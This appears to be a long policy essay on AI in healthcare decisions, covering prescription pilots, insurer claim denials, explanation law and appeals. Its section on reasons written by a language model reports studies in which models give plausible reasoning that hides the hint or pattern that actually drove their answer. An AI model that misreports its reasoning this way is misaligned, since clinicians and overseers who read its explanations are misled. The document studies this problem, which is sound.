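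In January 2026, Utah began a pilot that lets software from the company Doctronic autonomously renew prescriptions for $4 each. The pilot covers about 190 medicines, including drugs for blood pressure, diabetes and asthma. The state agreed not to enforce its unprofessional-conduct laws against Doctronic if the company keeps to a contract with safety and privacy protections, according to *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026). The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* bars the software from starting a prescription, changing a treatment or handling controlled substances.

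Human review decreases as Doctronic's pilot goes on. Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026), an essay by the physician Azra Bihorac, reports that Doctronic's physicians review the first 250 requests in each group of medicines before the software sends anything, and the next 1,000 afterward. After that, the software calls a clinician only when its own rules require it.

In April the Utah Medical Licensing Board, which had not been consulted, asked the state to suspend the pilot. The state refused, saying that a licensed physician was still reviewing every decision (KUER, *Utah dismisses medical board call to halt its pioneering AI prescription program*, 2026). That was a good reason to let the first phase continue, but it doesn't justify moving to the later phases, in which physicians stop reviewing every decision.

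The results so far are mixed. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* (2026) reports that after five months, the software had recommended renewal in 72 percent of cases and passed the rest to a physician. Physicians agreed with 91 percent of the recommended renewals and wanted more information, such as laboratory results, for the other 9 percent. Bihorac cites figures through September that local journalists later obtained. Of 2,317 requests, the software had completed fewer than 600. In 13 of the renewals that physicians reviewed, both reviewers disagreed with the software and had safety concerns. Doctronic reports 97 percent agreement with doctors and no adverse events. The state has asked ten volunteer clinicians to review the company's figures.

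The 9 percent are a reason for concern about the final phase, when nobody will be there to ask for the laboratory results. Some medicines on the list, such as levothyroxine for the thyroid, require blood tests for safe use. In a *JAMA Internal Medicine* article that Bihorac quotes, Jaiswal and colleagues found nothing in the public documents to show that the software has access to test results or doctors' notes. If it doesn't, an abnormal result will never trigger a rule telling it to call a physician.

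The FDA has signaled that it does not plan to intervene in Utah, although its guidance classifies software that gives treatment recommendations directly to patients as a device, according to the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026). The agency is considering a different approach for generative AI. In an August discussion paper, summarized in Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input For Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026), it suggested judging such devices by how autonomous they are and how much harm a wrong output could do, and evaluating them somewhat as hospitals evaluate physicians. The National Law Review's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that the paper sets no policy.

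In October, Utah went further and let an app from Nolla Health write new prescriptions for acne. The app scores photographs of the patient's face and chooses among eight creams and gels. Physicians review the prescriptions for the first 100 patients in advance, those for the next 400 weekly afterward, and then a monthly sample of at least 10 percent, according to HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor's Visit In One State* (2026). To move to the next stage of review, the software's decisions must match the physicians' at least 95 percent of the time, and it must never miss a "hard stop", meaning a patient who should not have the drug, according to Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026).

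A test on 100 patients is too small to show that the software never misses a hard stop. If it missed one in every hundred patients, it would still have about a 37 percent chance (0.99^100) of getting through the first 100 without a miss. In the last phase, physicians may leave nine prescriptions in ten unread. These numbers may be acceptable for acne cream, whose most likely side effects are redness and peeling, but they would be worrying for a heart medicine.

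### The insurer as reviewer

*How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them* (2023), by the ProPublica and Capitol Forum reporters Patrick Rucker, Maya Miller and David Armstrong, describes a system called PxDx at Cigna, one of the largest American insurers. PxDx checked each claim against a list of the tests and procedures that Cigna would pay for with the given diagnosis. Claims that didn't match went to one of the company's doctors, who could sign refusals in batches without opening the patients' files. Over two months in 2022, Cigna's doctors refused more than 300,000 claims in this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total.

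Cigna called the reporting biased and incomplete. It said that PxDx was a simple sorting tool that used no AI and sped up payment for common, inexpensive tests and procedures, and that the company reviewed these claims after treatment, so nobody was denied care. The timing matters, because these patients faced a bill rather than an interrupted course of therapy. But Cigna did not make clear in its reply what the doctors were for. Their signatures added nothing if the list was reliable enough to decide the claims, and 1.2 seconds was too short to judge any claim that needed a doctor, so the refusals were automated decisions whether or not the tool counts as AI.

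At least one other company has faced the same accusation as Cigna. *Regulation of AI in Prior Authorization and Claims Review* (2026), a brief from the health policy research organization KFF, mentions a federal case against a large claims administrator that allegedly refused claims in bulk without considering medical necessity in each one. The settlement included a fund to compensate patients.

Medicare Advantage has the clearest federal rule against such practices. Under regulations from 2023, an insurer may not decide medical necessity with software that ignores the patient's individual circumstances, and a health professional must review any denial based on medical necessity. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, added guidance in 2024 that covers a case almost exactly like the stroke patient's. An insurer may use software to predict how long a patient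 will need rehabilitation, but it may not stop paying merely because the predicted days have run out, and someone must first assess the patient's current condition.

People with other insurance have vaguer protection. Medicaid, the program for people on low incomes, requires its managed care companies to have "an individual" with suitable expertise decide on denials, but its regulations do not directly address automation. Employers' health plans must give members a "full and fair" review, but according to KFF, the Department of Labor had not explained as of May what that means when software is involved. In 2025, many insurers made a voluntary pledge to have medical professionals review clinical denials.

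In January 2026, CMS began the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) Model, a six-state pilot in traditional Medicare, which had required little prior authorization. Technology companies use AI to help review requests for certain services that CMS considers prone to waste, such as skin substitutes for wounds and some knee operations. CMS pays each company a share of the spending that its reviews avert, adjusted for its performance on quality measures. Only a licensed clinician may refuse a request, and doctors can resubmit a refused request as often as they like. But the clinician works for a company that generally earns more when it refuses more requests. A flat fee for each review would remove that motive, but also the company's reason to look hard for waste.

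State laws go further than the federal rules, but small differences in wording matter a great deal. For example, software might recommend ending the stroke patient's stay, and a doctor at the insurer might sign the refusal after a glance.

| Law | Who or what may refuse care as medically unnecessary |
|---|---|
| Nebraska, LB 77 | An AI-based algorithm may not be the "sole basis" of the refusal |
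| Illinois | Only a "clinical peer" may refuse, and an automated process may not be used alone |
| Texas, SB 815 | An automated system may not make the refusal "wholly or partly" |
| California, SB 1120 | Only a licensed physician or other competent licensed professional may refuse, after considering the treating clinician's recommendation and the patient's history and circumstances |

In Nebraska, the insurer could argue that the algorithm wasn't the only basis for the decision because the doctor's glance was another. Illinois law at least requires a suitably qualified person to make the decision, but it doesn't specify how much that person may rely on the software. The Texas wording is broader, and a court might have to decide whether a doctor who follows a prediction has let the software make part of the decision. California's law fits the problem best because it lists what the professional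 must consider. A doctor who hasn't opened the file can't have considered the patient's history, and a log of 1.2-second signatures would be good evidence that the doctor didn't open it.

All four laws restrict refusals and leave insurers free to approve care automatically. That is sensible if a wrongful denial is worse than an unnecessary payment. Other states have added different safeguards, according to KFF. Alabama requires decisions to reflect the patient's clinical history, Utah requires insurers to disclose their use of AI, and Washington requires them to apply it "fairly and equitably". Texas also lets its insurance commissioner inspect an automated system at any time, which could help enforce the state's other rules.

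Many patients fall outside these laws. Most workers with employer insurance belong to plans that the employer funds itself, and the federal Employee Retirement Income Security Act of 1974 (ERISA) generally exempts those plans from state insurance rules.

Congress could weaken the state laws further by preempting them, or overriding them with federal law. In 2025 congressional Republicans tried and failed to block state regulation of AI for ten years. That December, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The administration then asked Congress to preempt "cumbersome" ones, while sparing general laws against fraud and laws that protect consumers. It made no recommendation specific to health insurance, so a statute like California's could be either preempted or spared. California's law restricts a particular use of AI, but it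 also restates the old insurance rule that a qualified person must judge medical necessity.

### What real review takes

A reviewer first needs time. None of the four state provisions sets a minimum, and a fixed number of minutes would be too long for easy cases and too short for hard ones. Insurers could instead record how long each reviewer had the file open and give the figures to regulators. A very short time would prove that the reviewer had not thought about the case, although a long time would not prove that they had.

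The reviewer also needs information that the software did not supply. A physician who sees only Doctronic's summary can check whether the renewal follows from it, but not whether the summary left out last week's blood test. It probably also helps if the reviewer forms a view before seeing the software's recommendation, as the employee at Buijsman's insurer does.

Doctors can lose skill by relying on software. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025), Budzyń and colleagues studied experienced doctors at four Polish centers that had begun to use AI to find growths in the bowel. The doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28 percent of examinations before the AI was introduced, and in 22 percent of those they did without it afterward. The study was observational, so something else may have caused the drop. If the AI caused it,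 hospitals that count on doctors to catch the AI's mistakes will need to have them keep practicing without it.

Authority means that the reviewer can disagree with the software without being penalized. Casey Ross and Bob Herman reported in STAT in November 2023 that managers at naviHealth had set staff a target of keeping patients' rehabilitation stays within 1 percent of the length projected by the nH Predict algorithm. UnitedHealth has said the tool is only a guide and does not make coverage decisions. But under a target like that, employees may have to explain themselves only when they depart from the software too often. An organization that wants real review should require reviewers to give as good a reason for agreeing as for disagreeing, at least in a sample of cases.

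Finally, the reviewer needs some independence from whoever gains from the decision. Doctronic's own physicians check its software, and the company needs their agreement to expand. At Nolla, by contrast, a physician chosen by Utah's licensing board will oversee the prescription reviews. An insurer could give its reviewers some independence by paying them the same whatever they decide and keeping them out of the department responsible for costs. They would still be its employees, though, so a patient they refuse also needs someone outside the company who can overrule them.

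## Explaining a medical decision to patients and clinicians

Someone who asks why an insurer refused care, or why a doctor recommended a treatment, may want to know how the software works in general, which facts about the patient led to its output, what would have changed the result, or why the decision was right under the rules. People call all four of these "explanations", so an institution can truthfully claim to have explained a decision without telling the person what they need to know.

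### Four explanations of one denial

Suppose the insurer's software predicted that the stroke patient would need 17 days of rehabilitation, and the insurer stopped paying on day 17. These are four honest answers, with invented details.

| Explanation | What the insurer could tell the patient |
|---|---|
| How the model works | The software compares each patient with thousands of earlier ones by age, diagnosis and mobility, and predicts the length of stay. It is typically wrong by five days and has no information about help at home. |
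| Which inputs drove the output | The average stay is 21 days. Walking 20 meters with a frame took off 5 days, and living independently before the stroke took off 2. Age added 2 days and an earlier fall added 1. |
| What would have changed the result | If the therapist had recorded that the patient needed a helper's arm to walk, the prediction would have been 22 days. |
| Justifying reasons | The plan pays for a facility while a patient needs daily skilled therapy that they cannot practically get elsewhere. The therapist's notes from day 16 show that the patient walks and climbs stairs safely, so therapy at home would be enough. |

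The patient most needs the justifying reasons, because only they bear directly on whether the insurer should stop paying. The other answers concern the prediction, and even a good prediction about similar patients doesn't show that this one has recovered. The patient can dispute the justifying reasons, for example by pointing out that the notes left out a fall or that nobody at home can help on the stairs. According to Stanford Health Policy's *When AI Algorithms Decide Whether Your Insurance Will Cover Your Care*, tools that assess when a patient can leave a rehabilitation hospital rarely have data about support at home.

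A loan applicant who knows what would have changed the result can save more money and reapply. A patient refused care for walking too well can hardly change that, but might notice that the therapist ticked the wrong box.

The treating doctor needs to know which inputs drove the output in order to compare them with the patient's chart. The doctor also needs to know enough about the model to recognize what it leaves out. An appeal body needs the reasons that justify the decision and the evidence for them. If the insurer defends a denial by citing the model's prediction, the appeal body also needs to know how the model works and how often it is wrong.

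Explanations of the prediction are easy to misread. One popular method, SHAP, splits a prediction into the average prediction plus a contribution from each input:

*prediction = average + contribution 1 + contribution 2 + …*

For the stroke patient, that is 17 = 21 − 5 − 2 + 2 + 1. We can conclude from this that the prediction would have been 22 days without the walking result only if the model is additive, meaning that each input has its own effect whatever the others are. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a model that predicts heart disease. On a chart of similar patients, the contribution of age rises with age, but if one of those patients were older and otherwise the same, the model would predict a lower risk. The chart doesn't show that the contributions of other inputs, such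 as chest pain during exercise, can also change with age.

Advice about what would change a result can also fail. Günther and colleagues imagine a bank that tells a 32-year-old with $4,000 in her account to reapply when she has $14,000. Saving the money takes her two years, and if the bank uses a complicated model, it might refuse her at 34, or refuse her because she saved more than it suggested. They propose that whoever supplies an explanation should attach a card describing how far it holds, because the applicant has no other way to find out.

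### What the law requires

The CJEU's 2025 ruling on the GDPR's right to an explanation arose from a phone company's refusal to give an Austrian customer, called CK in the court papers, a ten-euro contract. The company had relied on a credit agency's assessment. The agency told CK that it had given certain social and demographic data equal weight, and the information it sent her suggested that her credit was very good, even though its assessment had led to the refusal.

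In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the CJEU held that a credit agency had to explain to a woman it had assessed, concisely and in plain language, the procedure and principles "actually applied" to her data. Neither a complex formula nor a description of every step would be sufficient, and the complexity of the processing did not excuse the agency from explaining it. The court suggested that it could be enough to tell her how far different data would have changed the result. The ruling therefore mainly concerns explanations of the output, and does not require a company to show that its criteria were good.

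The agency had also claimed trade secrecy. Austrian law generally denied people access to their data if it would expose a business secret, but the CJEU ruled that a country may not decide this in advance for all cases. A company that claims secrecy must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which decides case by case how much the person may see. This protects real secrets without letting companies decide what counts as secret. However, the CJEU ruled more than five years after an Austrian court had decided in CK's favor in October 2019, and that is too long for a patient in rehabilitation to wait.

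Many patients can't use this right because it applies to solely automated decisions, and a clinician usually makes the final one. Ankolekar (2026), in *The Right to Understand in Health Care AI*, calls this a paradox, since the human oversight meant to protect patients may weaken their claim to an explanation. The SCHUFA ruling helps only patients who can show that the software played a determining role in the decision.

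Article 86 of the AI Act partly fills that gap. It covers decisions that an organization takes "on the basis of" a high-risk system's output, even if a person makes them. According to the European Commission's *Article 86* page, the organization must give "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and of the main elements of the decision. Those elements could well include the reasons that justify the decision, which would go further than the CJEU did.

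But Article 86 applies only to uses listed in Annex III of the act, and only where EU law doesn't already provide the same right. The list includes emergency triage and public bodies' eligibility decisions, but medical devices come under Annex I, as the law firm Taylor Wessing notes. Ankolekar describes a radiologist whose software gives a lung nodule an 87 percent chance of being cancer. Article 86, as worded, doesn't appear to cover patients in this position, though Ankolekar reads the act as giving them a legal basis for asking why.

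Lawyers could also argue about when the right begins. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) ties the right's practical reach to the rules for high-risk systems, which start to apply to Annex III uses in December 2027. According to SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI*, the postponement covers three sections of Chapter III. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, so a patient could claim that the right already applies. That case would be difficult to win because the EU also postponed the rules that define a high-risk system. In *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), the consumer organization BEUC calls for official guidelines under which organizations would explain significant decisions without waiting for a request and give reasons whenever they refuse to do so.

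American law mainly requires insurers to give reasons that justify their decisions, whether or not they used software. Under ERISA, an employer's health plan must give the specific reasons for a denial in writing, in language its members can understand. If the denial is based on medical necessity, the plan must explain the clinical judgment or offer to do so free of charge. Since January 2026, Medicare Advantage insurers and some others have also had to give doctors a specific reason for refusing prior authorization for medical services.

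The stroke patient must decide whether to appeal before knowing the insurer's reasons. The Notice of Medicare Non-Coverage gives the date on which payment will end, but the insurer owes a detailed explanation, with the coverage rule and the facts of the case, only after the patient appeals.

None of these American rules expressly requires an insurer to explain a prediction. *Toward Responsible AI in Health Insurance Decision-Making* (Mello, Trotsyuk and colleagues, 2026) reports that fewer than a quarter of insurers tell doctors and hospitals when they have used AI. It also reports that patients appeal only a small fraction of denials, partly because they have trouble understanding the denial letters.

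### Secret formulas in Idaho and Arkansas

In Idaho, Medicaid pays for care that lets adults with developmental disabilities live at home instead of in an institution. An assessor visited each person every year, recorded needs such as help with eating and using the toilet, and entered the answers into a spreadsheet that calculated a budget. In 2011 the state cut many of these budgets, by as much as 42 percent according to the complaint published by Courthouse News. When lawyers asked how the state had calculated the amounts, it replied that this was a trade secret, one of them recalled on the ACLU's website. The ACLU, a civil liberties group, brought the lawsuit *K.W. v. Armstrong*, and within weeks a judge ordered the state to disclose the formula.

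The formula turned out to be simple. The software started from a fixed sum and adjusted it for each answer on a form, as Judge Lynn Winmill described in the U.S. District Court for the District of Idaho's *Memorandum Decision and Order* (2016). For one plaintiff, it started at $24,476.75, subtracted $3,190.68 for her age, added $8,881.87 for her living situation, and continued through the rest of the form.

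The data behind those amounts were poor. The state had started with 3,512 records, but so many contained errors or gaps that its statistical software could use only 733. One record gave a person's budget as $24 million. A program manager estimated that about 15 percent of participants might need more than the formula gave them, and the state had never checked how many budgets were too low. It had also abolished a process in which staff reconsidered budgets, which had led to increases in 62 percent of cases. That figure was a strong reason to keep the process, though it doesn't show that most budgets were wrong, because people with the worst budgets may have been the most likely to ask for reconsideration.

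Publishing the formula did not tell people why their own budgets had fallen. A federal appeals court had ruled in 2015 that the state's notices must contain enough detail for a person to prepare a response. In a later draft, the assessor could tick a box to confirm having "observed or verified" a change in the person's abilities. Winmill rejected it because an assessor who had relied on someone else's remark could tick the box without telling the person what the evidence was.

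The state also kept its scoring booklet out of appeal hearings because a publisher held the copyright, even though a few points could change a budget by thousands of dollars. Judge Winmill applied the *Mathews* test and found that the risk of error outweighed the publisher's interest. Like the CJEU nine years later, he tried to disclose what a person needed without disclosing everything, and suggested showing people the relevant pages under a protective order.

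Winmill held that the unreliable formula arbitrarily deprived people of their benefits and gave the state 90 days to submit four plans:

- improve the formula and test it regularly;
- define the "health and safety" standard that people had to meet to win a higher budget;
- let people use the scoring booklet to challenge their scores;
- secure a competent helper for each person before confirming a cut.

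The parties also agreed to let the public inspect and copy the formula. ACLU of Idaho (2023) reported that a judge had again refused to let the state keep its procedures secret. According to ACLU of Idaho's *K.W. v. Armstrong*, the state has still not introduced a fair replacement, and in 2024 the court appointed a special master to speed up the work.

A similar dispute arose in Arkansas after the state stopped relying on nurses' judgment to set home care hours for disabled people in 2016 and began using an algorithm. Many people lost hours, and Bradley Ledgerwood, who has cerebral palsy, sued along with others. The case, *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood*, revealed that the software handled cerebral palsy incorrectly. In 2017 the Arkansas Supreme Court upheld a temporary order against the algorithm, and in 2018 a trial judge blocked the algorithm because the state had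 not properly notified the public of the new rule.

Individual explanations alone would probably not have exposed these errors. An Idaho assessor could have truthfully written that a person now dressed without help, and that person still couldn't have known that the dollar amounts were calculated from a fifth of the records. Someone with expertise, not necessarily the patient, has to examine how the model works.

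### Whether an accurate model needs an explanation

Idaho's formula was opaque only because the state hid it, but many medical models are opaque even to their developers because they combine millions of numbers in ways no person can follow.

The philosopher Alex John London argued in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019) that relying on a tool no one fully understands is less unusual in medicine than it seems. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked, and still can't fully explain why lithium helps people with bipolar disorder. They use these drugs because experience and trials have shown that they help, whereas plausible theories about how the body works have often turned out to be wrong. London would therefore require developers to show that a model is accurate and reliable at a specific task, and would not give up accuracy to get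 an explanation.

The comparison is fair for a well-tested diagnostic model, but a drug trial measures whether patients get better, and a developer may have shown only that a model's output matches old records. The comparison also doesn't help the insurer much, because even if the software predicted every length of stay correctly, the insurer would still have to show that the stroke patient no longer met the plan's criteria.

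Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist, argued the same year for interpretable models, in which a person can follow the whole calculation. One example is a short list of points for a doctor to add up. Rudin objects to explaining an opaque model afterward. A completely faithful explanation, Rudin reasons, would be the same as the model, so nobody would need the original. An explanation that differs from the model must be wrong in some cases.

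Rudin also disputes that opaque models are usually more accurate than simple ones when the data consist of meaningful items such as age and test results. An insurer's data on rehabilitation patients are mostly of that kind, so the insurer should at least have to show that an opaque model predicts better than a simple one. Ankolekar warns that demands for transparency can push developers toward simpler models that diagnose less accurately. This loss of accuracy seems more likely for scans, whose inputs are pixels. Interpretability isn't enough by itself, since anyone could have followed the arithmetic in Idaho's spreadsheet.

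Marzyeh Ghassemi and colleagues, in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care* (2021), agree with Rudin that current explanations mislead but recommend thorough testing instead, a position close to London's. A heat map, for example, colors the parts of an X-ray that most influenced a model. It may highlight part of a lung without showing whether the model responded to signs of pneumonia or to something irrelevant in the same place. Clinicians have to judge which it was, and may assume that the model used the signs they would have looked for.

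*In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring, 2025) cites two studies that support critics of these explanations. In one, explanation methods produced reassuring results even for untrained models. In the other, people reported similar trust in a system whether its explanations were real or empty.

Hatherley and colleagues nonetheless think such explanations are worth having. People rely on human experts' stated reasons even though these often don't match how the experts reached their judgments. Scientists learn from simplified models they know to be false. In one experiment, explanations helped people predict how a model's output would change with its inputs, which could help a doctor decide how much weight to give the output. These are good replies to the claim that an imperfect explanation is worthless, but they don't show that clinicians with explanations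 notice more of a model's errors.

### Whether explanations help clinicians catch errors

Sarah Jabbour and colleagues tested this in a *JAMA* study published in December 2023. They asked 457 clinicians to diagnose hospital patients with acute respiratory failure from written cases and X-rays. Some saw predictions from models that the researchers had deliberately biased, for instance toward finding pneumonia in anyone aged 80 or over. Without explanations, the biased models lowered the clinicians' accuracy by 11.3 percentage points. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) reports that the drop was 9.1 points when the predictions came with heat maps as explanations, and that these did not help clinicians recognize the bias. The difference of about two points could easily be due to chance.

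Other experiments have been more encouraging. Hatherley and colleagues describe a 2024 study by Senoner and colleagues in which radiologists looked for lung lesions on chest X-rays. The radiologists were 4.7 points more accurate with heat maps than with the software's output alone, because they were more likely to follow the software when it was right and overrule it when it was wrong. The results may differ because a radiologist can see whether a highlighted spot contains a lesion, whereas a heat map of a lung doesn't reveal that the model is reacting to the patient's age.

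The format of an explanation and the reader's experience also affect how much it helps. *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025), a study of software for sleep medicine, describes an experiment by Prinster and colleagues in which radiologists did better when the explanation pointed to features of the image than when it compared the image with typical examples. They also became more receptive to the AI's advice, which would be a drawback when the advice was wrong. In a study by Gaube and colleagues, less experienced clinicians benefited most from explanations, while experts did not benefit significantly. Earlier work by the same group found that clinicians may say they distrust AI advice but follow it anyway.

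More recent evidence gives little reason to expect explanations to help most when the software is wrong. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), 27 participants answered after seeing a prediction and again after seeing an explanation of it. After the explanation, their accuracy stayed at 34 percent when the prediction was wrong and fell from 65 to 62 percent when it was right. An experiment this small could have missed a modest benefit.

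Hospitals could instead withhold doubtful predictions. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) tested this with 259 clinicians. The researchers hid all the wrong predictions and some of the right ones, which reduced the overall harm from automation bias but increased false negatives, in which a clinician misses a condition the patient has. They could hide every wrong prediction because they knew the answers. A hospital would have to estimate which ones were doubtful, so it would probably do worse.

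### Reasons written by a language model

The reasons a language model writes for its answer may not be what produced the answer. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Miles Turpin and colleagues gave models sample questions whose correct answer was always "A". The models then chose "A" more often on new questions, even when it was wrong, and wrote plausible arguments for it that almost never mentioned the pattern.

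Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic found a similar problem in 2025 with models that write out their reasoning before they answer. They added hints about the answer to the questions. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25 percent of the time and DeepSeek R1 did so 39 percent of the time. Much stronger models have since replaced both, so the percentages may be out of date. But a doctor who reads a model's reasoning still can't tell from the text alone whether something is missing.

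A correct answer doesn't guarantee sound reasons either. In a 2024 study that Ankolekar cites, Jin and colleagues gave GPT-4 questions about medical images and found flawed reasoning behind about a third of its correct answers. A clinician who learned from those explanations could pick up mistakes even though the answers were correct.

Mello and colleagues suggest that insurers could use AI to write clearer denial letters with specific reasons, which would help patients who can't understand the current ones. AI could also easily write a persuasive paragraph about how well a patient manages stairs and a walking frame when the insurer's actual reason was that the predicted 17 days had run out. An appeal body could check the paragraph against the therapist's notes, and might find the denial justified regardless of what prompted it. But it might never learn that the insurer had stopped paying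 because of the prediction, which CMS does not allow. To guard against this, insurers could have their reviewers record their own reasons before any software drafts the letter, and include the prediction in the file that goes to the appeal body.

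## Appealing a medical decision

Insurers usually decide the first appeal against their own refusals, so a patient may be refused twice before an outsider reviews the case. The appeal process and deadlines depend on who provides the insurance.

### The stages of an appeal

Federal rules set these main deadlines for care that a doctor has requested in advance.

| Stage | Employer or individual plan | Medicare Advantage |
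|---|---|---|
| Insurer's first decision | 15 days, or 72 hours if urgent | 7 days, or 72 hours if urgent |
| Patient's time to appeal to the insurer | 180 days | 65 days |
| Insurer's answer | 30 days, or 72 hours if urgent | 30 days, or 72 hours if urgent |
| Outside review | Patient must ask within four months; answer within 45 days, or 72 hours if urgent | Insurer must forward the case itself; answer within 30 days, or 72 hours if urgent |
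| After that | Court | Administrative law judge, Medicare Appeals Council, then court |

The patient's time to appeal starts with the denial notice. In the internal appeal, the patient or doctor asks the insurer to reconsider and can add evidence, such as a scan the first reviewer never saw. If the insurer refuses again, an independent organization reviews the case, and the insurer must accept its decision. KFF notes that the Affordable Care Act gave people with private coverage this external review. External review mainly covers disputes over medical judgment, so it seldom helps a patient whose plan excludes the treatment.

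Medicare Advantage patients who lose the outside review have 60 days to ask for a hearing before an administrative law judge, a federal official who works separately from CMS. The dispute must be worth at least $200 in 2026. No statute sets a deadline for the judge's decision in these cases. The Medicare Appeals Council can review the ruling. A federal court can then review the case if the dispute is worth at least $1,960.

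The stroke patient has a faster route because the insurer is ending care that has already begun. The Notice of Medicare Non-Coverage must arrive at least two days before payment stops, and the patient has until noon on the day before it stops to call a Quality Improvement Organization, which is an outside reviewer. The reviewer generally decides by the day payment ends. Patients who miss the deadline can still appeal, but they may have to pay for their stay while they wait. Those who lose can ask the same organization to reconsider and can then go to the judge.

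The Department of Labor's regulations spell out much of what ERISA's "full and fair review" means for employer plans. The plan must let the member see all relevant documents free of charge and submit new evidence. The person who decides the appeal may not be the person who made the first decision or their subordinate, and may not defer to that decision. If the case depends on medical judgment, the plan must consult a suitably trained health professional who had no part in the first decision.

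The department wrote these rules for decisions made by people, and software could weaken them. A new doctor might decide the appeal after reading a summary by the same program that recommended the refusal. This would meet the regulations' requirement for a different reviewer, but the doctor may see only what the program selected. A plan seeking an independent review would give the doctor the original file.

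State AI laws often can't fill this gap. ERISA overrides state laws that relate to employee benefit plans, but not those that regulate insurance. If an employer buys insurance, California can regulate how the insurer reviews claims. If the employer pays the claims itself and hires an insurer only for the paperwork, ERISA bars the state from treating the plan as an insurance company. California's rule about who may refuse care may therefore protect only some of the people whose cards carry the same insurer's logo.

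The other neighbor can sue under ERISA, but a court will generally award only the refused benefit and perhaps legal fees, not compensation for harm the delay caused. Many plans also give their administrators discretion, and judges then usually reverse only unreasonable decisions. This makes external review more valuable than a lawsuit for most patients, since the outside doctors consider the case afresh.

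### What overturn rates prove

Few patients appeal when an insurer refuses to authorize care. Medicare Advantage insurers refused 4.1 million prior authorization requests in full or in part in 2024, or 7.7 percent of the total, according to KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026). Patients or their doctors appealed 11.5 percent of those refusals, and insurers at least partly reversed 80.7 percent of the decisions appealed. Mello and colleagues cite KFF's figure for 2023, which was nearly 82 percent.

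Even if about four in five appeals succeed, the share of all denials that are wrong could be much lower or higher, because nobody has reviewed the denials that patients didn't appeal. Suppose an insurer refuses 1,000 requests, patients appeal 100 of the refusals and 82 of the appeals succeed. The insurer wrongly refused between 82 requests (8.2 percent), if the other 900 refusals were all correct, and 982 (98.2 percent), if they were all wrong.

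If patients appeal a share *a* of denials and win a share *w* of those appeals, the share of denials that were wrong is *aw* + (1 − *a*)*u*, where *u* is the share of unappealed denials that were wrong. The value of *u* could be anything from 0 to 1. The patients who appeal may have the strongest cases, which would make *u* lower than *w*. But some patients who don't appeal are too ill or confused to do so, and their cases may be just as strong.

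*w* can be misleading by itself, as federal figures for care after a hospital stay show. *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* (HHS Office of Inspector General, 2026), from the federal health department's watchdog, covers how 19 insurers handled requests for admission to skilled nursing facilities in June 2024. A companion report, *The Three Largest Medicare Advantage Organizations Denied Requests for Long-Term Acute Care* (HHS Office of Inspector General, 2026), covers two more intensive kinds of care. The last column of the table shows the formula applied to both reports' figures.

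| Refused requests | Appealed | Appeals that succeeded | Possible share wrongly refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| All Medicare Advantage, 2024 | 11.5% | 80.7% | 9% to 98% |
| Skilled nursing facilities | 18% | 95% | 17% to 99% |
| Inpatient rehabilitation | 31% | 43% | 13% to 82% |
| Long-term care hospitals | 36% | 36% | 13% to 77% |

Patients won 95 percent of appeals about nursing facilities and 36 percent of those about long-term care hospitals. The minimum share of refusals that were wrong differs much less, at 17 percent for nursing facilities and 13 percent for long-term care hospitals.

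Even these ranges depend on the assumption that every successful appeal corrects a mistake. KFF points out that some requests lack the required paperwork, so the insurer may have been right to refuse on the evidence it had. Insurers also have a reason to concede appeals. If an insurer upholds its refusal, the case goes to an independent reviewer, and losing there lowers the plan's star rating, according to KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Deny Prior Authorization Requests for Post Acute Care* (2026). UnitedHealth reversed 99.7 percent of its appealed nursing facility refusals, according to Becker's *Feds shed light on Medicare Advantage post-acute care denials*. A company that concedes nearly every appeal may have decided that contesting them isn't worth the trouble. That would still be alarming, because whether patients got care would depend on whether they appealed.

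The way to find *u* is to review a random sample of refusals, including those nobody appealed. The inspector general did this in 2022 with 250 prior authorization refusals from one week of June 2019, and estimated that 13 percent of such refusals met Medicare's coverage rules. That is near the bottom of the range, but 13 percent of the 4.1 million refusals in 2024 would be more than 500,000. The sample is too old to show the effect of newer software. CMS could repeat the review every year and publish the result for each insurer.

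### The suit over nH Predict

Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old man from Wisconsin, broke his leg and ankle in 2022. UnitedHealthcare paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation, and his family then paid for nearly a year of care until he died, according to *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands* in HEALTH CARE un-covered, a newsletter critical of insurers. Lokken's estate and another family sued UnitedHealth and naviHealth in November 2023, and other patients joined the suit.

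The nH Predict tool bases its predictions on about six million earlier patients. The plaintiffs allege that UnitedHealth let these predictions override treating doctors and stopped paying for care on that basis. Thubron reports in *UnitedHealthcare accused of using AI that denies critical medical care coverage* that they also say the tool did not account for patients' other illnesses or infections they caught in the facility. Patients could typically have up to 100 days in a nursing home after a three-day hospital stay, but the plaintiffs say patients rarely got past 14 days before UnitedHealth began refusing payment.

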